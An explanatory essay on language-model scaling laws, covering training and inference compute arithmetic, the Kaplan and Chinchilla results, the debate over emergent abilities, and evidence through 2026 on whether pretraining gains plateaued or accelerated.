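# Scaling, cost and access: will more computation keep improving language models, and who can afford to use them?

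## What does it mean to scale a language model, and what is there to pay for?

A language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. Large ones run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and a growing range of software that writes code, answers questions and sorts documents. Scaling a language model means making it bigger or training it on more text, usually both, and either way it takes more computation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at the American company OpenAI (2020), found that a model's errors shrink smoothly as the computation used to train it grows. Many people concluded that better AI was now largely a matter of buying more computers. Whether they were right depends partly on how the models behave and partly on money, and the costs are easier to understand once one knows what the computers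 do.

### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The web pages on which Kaplan and colleagues trained their models contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. The vocabulary had 50,257 different tokens. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

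Developers begin with pretraining. The training program feeds the model text that people have written, the model produces its probabilities for the next token, and the program compares them with the token that came next. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers by which the model multiplies its input, so that the correct token would have received a slightly higher probability. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next token. Lynch (2021), in *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI*, likened the task to a phone's autocomplete. The comparison describes the task fairly but understates what a model learns from it, since predicting the next word of a physics solution or a French translation is easier with some knowledge of physics or French.

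*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, the model that most people had in mind in 2021. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was pretrained on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. The 300 billion is the number of tokens processed, which differs from the size of the dataset. The team went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but used less than half of its largest collection of web pages, because it thought Wikipedia was the better text.

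The measure of a language model's success is its loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.3, and certainty gives zero. The average over text that the model has not seen is the pretraining loss. Its exponential, the perplexity, is easier to picture. On the Penn Treebank, an old standard collection of English text, GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5, compared with 35.8 for its predecessor, GPT-2. This means that GPT-3 was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, instead of 36 for GPT-2.

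### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication. Two rules of thumb cover most of what anyone needs:

- operations to train a model ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- operations to produce one token ≈ 2 × parameters

A language model uses each parameter once per token, for one multiplication and one addition, so a prediction takes 2 operations per parameter for each token. Training must also work out how to change every parameter. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers at Google DeepMind, gives the derivation. At each layer of the network, the program calculates how the loss depends on that layer's parameters, and then how it depends on the layer's input, so that it can carry the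 correction back to the previous layer. Each of these calculations takes as many operations as the original prediction, which brings the total for training to 6 operations per parameter for each token.

For GPT-3, the first rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Brown and colleagues' more detailed count was 3.14 × 10²³. The second rule gives 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A machine that sustained a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations a second would need ten years to train GPT-3 and about a quarter of a second to do the arithmetic for a 500-word answer.

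The rules leave out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. The computation attention requires grows with the length of the text. By Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula, attention adds less than 1.5 per cent to GPT-3's computation, even when the text fills the model's whole window of 2,048 tokens. But the omission matters a good deal for models that process whole books. According to How To Scale Your Model, attention becomes the larger part of the training arithmetic in a large present-day model at around 64,000 tokens.

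Mixture-of-experts models need a different correction. They send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so most of their parameters sit idle at any moment, and only the active ones belong in the sum. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the rule of 6 to a number of recent models in this way. Two of them make an instructive comparison with GPT-3 (the last column follows from the rule of 2):

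| Model | Parameters active per token | Training tokens | Operations to train | Operations per token produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ | 3.4 × 10⁹ |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion (of 400 billion) | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |

Using all 400 billion of Trinity Large's parameters in the rule would overstate its training compute about thirtyfold. Qwen3-1.7B has a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters and needs a hundredth of the computation to run, but it took more computation to train. So "a bigger model" is ambiguous, and a parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much computation went into training. A developer can also choose, within limits, to use more computation in training so that the model needs less each time it runs.

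### Three bills

The developer pays for training once, before the model has any customers, and mistakes are expensive to fix. Brown and colleagues tried to remove any passages from GPT-3's training text that also appeared in the tests they planned to give it, but a bug in their filter left some in. When they found the bug, they decided that training the model again would cost too much, so they estimated how much the remaining passages had affected the test results.

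Which computation counts as training has become a legal question, because the EU's AI Act attaches duties to models above certain amounts of training compute. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company checking whether its model falls into the Act's most demanding class adds up the computation used for pretraining, for any later training before release, and for generating private synthetic training text, including text it threw away. The Commission asks for an estimate accurate to within 30 per cent and lets companies leave out exploratory experiments whose only product was what the staff learned from them. Those experiments also cost money, so the training compute of a finished model understates what it took to develop it.

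Running a model, called inference, takes computation at every use. Training takes 6 operations per parameter per training token, and producing a token takes 2 per parameter. A model of any size has therefore used as much computation in inference as in training once it has produced three times as many tokens as it trained on. For GPT-3, that is 900 billion tokens. According to OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), the model was then generating 4.5 billion words a day for more than 300 applications. At that rate, and at 1.4 tokens per word, it would produce 900 billion tokens in under five months.

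This is a rough figure. It assumes that the full-size model generated every word, and it leaves out the computation needed to read customers' requests, which would shorten the time if included. Operations also don't convert neatly into dollars, because chips generating one token at a time spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Still, the cost of running a popular model is clearly significant compared with the cost of training it, even though training gets most of the attention.

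The third cost is adapting a model to a particular job, and the customer often pays it. For example, an online shop might want to adapt a model to sort its reviews by whether the complaint is about the product or the delivery.

The shop could use few-shot prompting, which means putting worked examples into the model's input. The input would list labelled reviews, such as "The kettle leaked on day two: product. Arrived three weeks late: delivery." It would end with the new review and a colon, so that the most likely next token is the label. The model's parameters don't change. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in its context window. Preparing the examples costs almost nothing, but the shop pays to process them again with each review. Twenty examples of 50 tokens each add 1,000 tokens to a 50-token review, so each request takes 21 times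 the arithmetic of the review alone, unless the model's owner stores the processed examples for reuse.

The shop could instead use fine-tuning, which is further training of the finished model on reviews that someone has already sorted. This does change the parameters, and afterwards the model needs no examples in its input. *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2021) reports that 1,000 to 10,000 labelled documents are often enough. At 50 tokens a review, 10,000 reviews come to half a million tokens. By the rule of 6, a single pass through them with GPT-3 would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, or one six-hundred-thousandth of what pretraining took. But the shop ends up with its own version of all 175 billion parameters, which somebody has to store and keep loaded on expensive chips for one customer.

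Which of these the shop can do depends on where the model runs. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, an interface through which customers send requests to a model that stays on its owner's computers. The customer needs no special hardware and pays by the token, but can fine-tune the model only if the owner allows it. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The user pays no charge per token but has to supply the computers. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a much smaller open-weight model. Gruetzemacher and Paradice pointed out that a researcher could fine-tune it for free on Google's Colab service with a few dozen lines of code. OpenAI also had a halfway option for GPT-3, which automated the choice of examples in few-shot prompting. Customers supplied their labelled examples, and the system added the ones most like each new text to the prompt.

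### The forecast as it stood in 2021

Gruetzemacher and Paradice were writing for researchers in information systems, a field that studies how organisations use computers and often analyses large numbers of reviews or social media posts. They reviewed 55 text-mining papers from the field's three leading journals, dated 2016 to 2020, and found that none had used a transformer language model, the family that includes BERT and GPT-3, though one cited BERT as an idea for future work. The forecast was part of their plea to colleagues to learn these tools soon, because they expected the tools to get much better. They wrote that gains from scaling were "not expected to plateau anytime soon", citing Kaplan and colleagues. They also drew on an earlier survey in which AI practitioners expected growing computing resources to drive progress for another decade.

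Stanford University held a workshop where researchers from OpenAI and several universities discussed GPT-3. Several of them also expected the trend to continue in models much larger than GPT-3, according to the workshop's report, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021).

It helps to take this forecast apart, because it contains four claims that could fail separately:

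1. Loss will keep falling as developers spend more training compute.
2. Capability will follow loss, so that models which predict text better will also do more useful things.
3. Someone will pay for the larger training runs.
4. People outside the companies that build the largest models will get to use them.

OpenAI's scaling result is direct evidence only for the claim about loss. Even for loss, Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend must flatten before it reaches zero, although they saw no sign of this yet. The forecast seems stronger than it is partly because "performance" can mean different things. Kaplan and colleagues use it for loss on held-out text, but when Gruetzemacher and Paradice, citing the same result, wrote that "performance" would go on scaling, their readers would naturally have thought of tasks like sorting reviews.

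Brown and colleagues found some evidence for that further step. Lower loss brought consistent gains across a broad range of language tasks, though GPT-3 still did poorly on a few, including judging whether one sentence follows from another. But Lynch reports that participants in the Stanford workshop were surprised by GPT-3's abilities, given that they came from simply adding data and computation. If specialists can know the loss curve and still not predict the abilities, the curve is a poor guide to which abilities will appear, or when. Loss can fall smoothly while a task stays out of reach for years or becomes easy in a single generation of models.

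We can't tell from a scaling curve who will pay for training. One participant at the workshop compared training a model like GPT-3 to running a large particle accelerator, mainly because both take many kinds of expertise. The comparison also applies to funding. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled an accelerator because of its projected cost, even though its tunnel was already partly dug.

Gruetzemacher and Paradice expected costs to rise with performance, perhaps so far that researchers could not afford the strongest models. OpenAI had begun to license GPT-3 through its API, and the two researchers expected its prices to be "extreme" for fine-tuning and more reasonable for few-shot prompting. If other companies did the same, many academics and firms might be priced out, at least for their less important projects. But Gruetzemacher and Paradice also thought that a company charging high prices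 has good reason to make its product easy to use, and that research on efficiency might lower costs, though they did not estimate how quickly. Some at the Stanford workshop wanted to give universities the resources to build and evaluate such models themselves.

This is slightly at odds with the rest of their paper. Their main practical advice to colleagues was to fine-tune, which they expected to become unaffordable on the best models. A researcher trying to follow that advice in 2021 could fine-tune BERT for free or pay to send prompts to GPT-3, which was over 500 times its size.

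## What did OpenAI's scaling laws find, and why did they support a forecast?

The forecasters of 2021 were extrapolating from small models. Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. Their largest model was less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3.

The shape of the network turned out to matter very little. At a similar number of parameters, a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The loss depended instead on the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the training compute. As long as the other two were not holding the model back, the loss followed a power law in each of these: it equalled a constant divided by the quantity, all raised to a fixed exponent. Researchers call such fitted formulas scaling laws. The last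 two columns of this table follow from the exponents:

| Quantity | Exponent | Cut in loss from a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Training text | 0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Training compute, divided in the best way | 0.050 | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |

### Why the line is straight

On a logarithmic axis, each step multiplies by ten instead of adding a fixed amount. A power law drawn on two such axes is a straight line, as one can see by taking logarithms of the law for compute:

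- loss = (constant / compute)^0.050
- log(loss) = 0.050 × log(constant) − 0.050 × log(compute)

The second line is the equation of a straight line with a slope of −0.050. From any point on that line, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. Going from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations cuts the loss by the same percentage as going from 10²³ to 10²⁴, though the later step takes 100,000 times as many extra operations.

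To halve the loss, developers have to increase compute by a factor of 2^(1/0.050), which is 2²⁰, or about a million. If they multiplied their compute by five each year, this would take between eight and nine years, since 5⁸ is about 390,000 and 5⁹ is about 2 million.

Small changes in loss are larger than they look. A model with a loss of 3 has a perplexity of 20. Cutting the loss by 11 per cent lowers the perplexity to 14.5, and halving the loss would lower it to 4.5.

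The line appealed to forecasters because it ran without a visible bend over a hundred-million-fold range of compute. Brown and colleagues soon tested it further when they trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, along with six tiny models. They found that the power law continued for another factor of a hundred in compute with only small deviations. A developer could therefore estimate the loss of an expensive model from a series of cheap ones. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued that scaling laws "de-risk" investment in this way. They worked at the AI company Anthropic, and their group included Kaplan and several of his co-authors on the original paper.

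OpenAI's scaling laws gave good reason to expect lower loss from the next few increases in compute, but weaker reason to expect the trend to continue indefinitely. Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why the laws held, and they acknowledged that this made it difficult to know when to trust them.

### Where the lines collide

Kaplan's team noted that the lines must eventually flatten because text is partly unpredictable. A power law falls towards zero, but even a perfect model would have some loss, since nobody can be sure which word follows "She opened the door and saw".

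Their formulas also contradict each other when extended far enough. They advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." But if text grows that slowly, the data law implies that loss falls with compute at an exponent of only about 0.03, while the compute law gives an exponent of 0.05. At some point, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows.

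Kaplan and colleagues put the collision at about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, for a model with a trillion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens to a loss of 1.7. They warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The collision was still orders of magnitude beyond their own models, but later the same year GPT-3 used more than a third of that compute.

They conjectured that the collision might mark the point where a transformer has extracted all the reliable information in text. It now looks more likely that their advice about how much text to use was wrong.

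### The Chinchilla correction

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, revisited how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. The compute-optimal split gives the lowest loss for that amount of compute. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best split by three methods.

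They began by training models of each size for four different lengths of time. For any amount of compute, they could then look up which run had reached the lowest loss. Next they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. A model that is too small can't make good use of all the text, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has seen enough. The losses therefore form a valley, with the best size at the bottom. Finally, the team fitted a single formula to the results of all the runs:

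- loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinite text. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite training text.

The three methods gave similar answers. Parameters and text should each grow roughly as the square root of compute, so ten times the compute should go to a model about three times larger, trained on about three times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend about 20 training tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 had 1.7. By the rule of 6, GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³ operations would have been enough to train a model of 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which matches the recommended ratio.

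The new split also removes most of the contradiction in the earlier formulas. If text grows as the square root of compute, then under the data law the loss falls with an exponent of 0.5 × 0.095, or 0.0475. That is almost the same as the compute law's 0.050, so the two laws conflict only at a far larger amount of compute.

To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, it averaged 65.1 per cent against Gopher's 54.4. Running Chinchilla took about a quarter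 of the computation needed to run Gopher.

This is strong evidence that Gopher was too big for its training compute, but it is a single comparison, because the team could not afford others at that scale. They also saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute than a power law implies. If so, even their rule gives model sizes that are too large.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the training schedule for Kaplan's team favouring larger models. Training programs usually make smaller adjustments to the parameters as a run goes on, and much of the improvement comes near the end, when the adjustments are small. Kaplan's team used a schedule about 130 billion tokens long for all its models and took the losses for shorter runs from partway through. Those losses were too high, because a run planned to stop there would already have made its small, final adjustments. The error was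 worst for the shortest runs, which are the ones possible on small computing budgets. This made training a smaller model for longer look better than it was at small budgets, so the best model size appeared to rise too steeply as budgets grew.

Another explanation is how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers. This table hardly matters in a large model, but *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) estimates that it makes up half of a model with about 20 million parameters. The paper reports a simulation of 20 models in the size range Kaplan's team had used, with losses taken from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. When the embeddings were left out, the best model size appeared to grow with compute at an exponent close to Kaplan's 0.73, instead of about 0.5. Barkeshli, Alfarano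 and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced the discrepancy the same way in their own experiments. The counting alone nearly explains the gap, so it is hard to say how much the schedule contributed.

### Checking the check

Hoffmann and colleagues had also made a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that the published constants for the single formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods gave 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from a chart in Hoffmann's paper, working out each model's loss from the colour of its dot.

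Their re-fit gave about 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with the other methods. The original fitting program had stopped before it found the best constants, as the DeepMind team confirmed, and rounding in the published paper made the fit worse. The program's early stop also explained why the published margins of error were so narrow. To earn them honestly, the team would have needed about 600,000 training runs. So the 20-token rule survived, and the formula behind it changed. With the re-fitted constants it is:

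- loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

Applying the formula to Gopher and Chinchilla shows where each model loses out:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for limited parameters | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.000 | 1.974 |

Limited text adds more than twice as much to Gopher's predicted loss as limited parameters do, which is why a smaller model trained on more text did better. These figures are extrapolations, because the formula was fitted to models of up to about 16 billion parameters. Strikingly, the two models' predicted losses differ by only 1.3 per cent, while their MMLU scores differ by more than seven percentage points.

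The irreducible term also changes how to read the million-fold figure. Under this formula, the loss never falls below 1.82, so no amount of compute could take it from 3 to 1.5. The part above 1.82 falls much faster than Kaplan's exponent suggests. If a developer keeps to the best split, ten times the compute cuts that part by about a third, and halving it takes about 49 times the compute, or about two and a half years of fivefold annual growth.

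The two calculations describe similar curves but give very different impressions of how quickly scaling improves a model. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it could significantly improve what a model can do. But nobody knows exactly where the floor is. Hoffmann and colleagues originally estimated it at 1.69, and the re-fit moved it by 0.12, which is almost as large as Chinchilla's two penalties combined.

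The rule of 20 training tokens per parameter minimises loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, notes that developers now train some models far past this ratio to reduce that cost. Qwen3-1.7B had about 21,000 training tokens per parameter, roughly a thousand times what the rule recommends.

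### Why should there be a law at all?

A popular theory is that the power laws come from the text. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law known as Zipf's law, in which a few words are extremely common and a very large number are rare. The same might be true of the many separate patterns a model has to learn. If their usefulness for prediction falls off as a power law, the model would learn the common ones first and then rarer ones, each reducing the loss by less. The loss would then follow a power law too.

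Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data must contain a power law for the loss to follow one. They built a random network of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 links, and generated sequences by following randomly chosen links from point to point. They then trained small transformers to predict the next point. No point in such a network has vastly more links than the rest, so the data contain nothing like Zipf's law. The loss still followed power laws in both parameters and data. The researchers also fitted exponential curves, but the power laws had squared errors about 7 times smaller for parameters and 24 times smaller for data.

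Some of this is ordinary statistics. If someone estimated the probability of each move by counting moves, their excess loss would shrink in proportion to one over the number of moves they had seen, which is a power law. But that doesn't explain the exponents in real language. When the researchers trained models on increasingly simplified versions of English, the exponent for parameters changed steadily, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5.

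This should make us somewhat more confident that the power laws are not a quirk of the web pages OpenAI used. It is much weaker evidence about how long they will last. There is still no accepted theory that predicts the exponents for language. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula often fits the data significantly worse than other methods, so it is best to treat its floor and exponents as convenient approximations.

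### From lower loss to new abilities

The loss curve doesn't show how particular abilities will change. Kaplan and colleagues compared it to steady growth in the whole economy, which doesn't reveal the technologies behind it. Ganguli and colleagues compared it to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a particular day. The loss is an average over many tasks, and any single task is a tiny part of it.

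They gave three examples:

- GPT-3-type models with under 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 per cent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model managed 8 per cent and the full GPT-3 managed 80.
- Versions of Gopher with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. The full model scored 60.
- In a family of Google models that write short programs, the share of programs that solved the problem rose from 6 to 13 per cent when the model roughly doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

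Ganguli and colleagues argued that the predictable loss gives companies a reason to build larger models, but that the consequences are hard to anticipate because the models' abilities are unpredictable. Some abilities may stay unknown even after training because nobody has yet tried a prompt that would reveal them.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One of their cases shows the risk of declaring a task out of reach. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design was at fault. Google's PaLM, which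 has the same general design but used about eight times as much training compute, later did clearly better than chance.

Wei and colleagues warned against treating these thresholds as fixed. Better training text might produce the same ability in a smaller model. Chinchilla, for example, scored higher than Gopher on MMLU with a quarter of the parameters.

### Are the jumps real?

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their case. Suppose an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. A test that gives no credit for partly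 correct answers would show a sudden jump, even though the model was improving steadily.

If we crudely assume that GPT-3 gets each of the three digits in an addition right independently, whole-answer accuracies of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to 22, 43 and 93 per cent per digit. The climb is still steep, but less sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues re-plotted results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, though they allowed that some real jumps might exist.

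Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models that scored near chance. But they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tests, where errors cannot compound over a long answer. And they thought a strict scoring rule could not explain why the intermediate steps of a solution suddenly become better than random. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, adds that performance on several tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from the phonetic alphabet, still jumps after the change of measure.

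A smooth measure can mislead too, because it can improve when the model's ability has not. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives the example of the Brier score, which penalises a model according to how far its probabilities are from the correct answer. Suppose a test has four options per question, and each option is correct equally often. A model that always gives option A a probability of 100 per cent gets an average penalty of 1.5. If it instead gives every option 25 per cent, the penalty halves to 0.75, although the model still cannot tell which option is right. The paper therefore argues for measures that reflect whether a model can distinguish right options from wrong ones, and reports that on such measures some abilities appear only once the pretraining loss falls below a certain level.

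If so, loss would be a better guide to abilities than model size. A forecaster would still need to know the level of loss at which each ability appears, and so far people have mostly found these levels after a model has reached them.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposedly new abilities to few-shot prompting combined with memory and knowledge of language. This fits with Brown and colleagues' finding that larger models often gain more from examples in the prompt. But I think this explains where an ability comes from better than it explains whether anyone could have predicted it.

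A jump can matter to someone who wants to use the model even if it is an artefact of scoring, because a three-digit answer with two correct digits is still wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues' findings imply that a forecaster may be able to predict the useful ability by tracking accuracy digit by digit, but not by tracking only whole answers.

The best evidence that some jumps are real comes from watching individual models learn. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined copies of small models saved throughout training. The models came in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten models of each size that started from different random parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The researchers tracked the probability each model gave to the correct next token. This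 measure is continuous, so a jump could not be the result of a pass mark. The probability stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

The timing of the jump depended partly on chance. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. The jump coincided with parts of the network beginning to attend to the relevant earlier tokens. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. This is good evidence of a sudden change inside the model, though the models were tiny by current standards and the tasks very simple.

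It also suggests how a model's average loss can fall smoothly even when its abilities appear suddenly. The model may learn thousands of small skills, each abruptly and at a somewhat random time, so that the individual drops in loss average out. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of measure explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them. Researchers don't yet know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

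## Has the forecast held up to the end of 2026?

By late 2024, some of the people who had done most to establish scaling thought it was reaching its limits. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time of GPT-3, told Reuters in November that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At the NeurIPS conference a month later, he explained that although computers keep getting better, there is only one internet to train on. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

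OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and its test results seemed to bear this out. GPT-4.5 scored 137 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many tests. OpenAI's o1, released two months earlier, scored 142, and the margins of error don't overlap. o1 was a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. It had less pretraining than GPT-4.5 but better training afterwards. That later training used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

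The plateau claim combined two ideas, that pretraining had stopped producing gains and that AI progress was slowing. The claim about overall progress was already wrong when people made it. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models. The claim about pretraining was harder to check because it depended on the pretraining loss of recent models, which companies kept secret until November 2026.

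### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's current chief scientist broke with that secrecy by publishing the loss of OpenAI's base models (models that have only been through pretraining) since GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wanted AI companies to agree on levels of loss that none of them would go below until they could better understand and monitor their models. Pachocki thought this justified publishing the figures, even though they would help competitors.

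OpenAI measured every model's loss on the same sample of its own computer code, which it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Recent models are below 0.8, and according to Pachocki, a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

A loss of 0.99 is a perplexity of 2.7, and 0.76 is a perplexity of 2.1. These losses are much lower than those of Gopher and Chinchilla, but they were measured on code, which is more repetitive than prose and easier to predict. The floor of 1.82 estimated from DeepMind's experiments therefore does not apply to them.

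Anthropic replied twelve days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. (This is Jared Kaplan, the first author of OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper, who is now Anthropic's chief science officer.) Epoch AI's scores, in the last column, are close to Anthropic's:

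| Model | Released | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |

The plateau claim looks half right. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025, the loss of OpenAI's main models fell by less than 0.01. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss had hardly changed by GPT-5.2 either, almost three years after GPT-4. He concludes that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from what happened after pretraining.

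But GPT-4.5, the model that people cited as evidence of the plateau, is the exception. Its loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's, so pretraining a larger model still lowered the loss. It also scored about ten points higher than GPT-4o, but that gain looked less impressive because OpenAI had gained 15 to 22 points from reinforcement learning, with no meaningful change in loss.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. The new tokenizer has about twice as large a vocabulary, so it can cover the same text with fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If it used 10 per cent fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, the loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 1.01 for a model that predicted the code exactly as well as before. An uncorrected change of that size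 would be much larger than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and would mean that pretraining had improved more in those years than the figures indicate.

### Seven times faster

More surprisingly, the loss in OpenAI's data has recently begun to fall much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, plotted the loss of the 13 models against their release dates. They fitted two straight lines joined at a break, which came in February 2026. Before the break, the loss fell by 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times faster.

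The typical probability that a model assigns to the correct next token used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one.

The size of the acceleration depends on which models one counts. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as the much older GPT-4.5, so some of the fall in 2026 only brought OpenAI's main models level with what its largest one had already achieved. OpenAI's lowest loss to date fell by about 0.017 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, then by at least 0.066 a year from GPT-4.5 to the model at 0.76, which existed by November 2026 at the latest. That is still a fourfold acceleration, but a less startling one, and it rests on very few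 models.

In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers another, fairly mundane explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of accumulated improvements, and then quickly scaled up on computers it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR's analysis for leaving it out.

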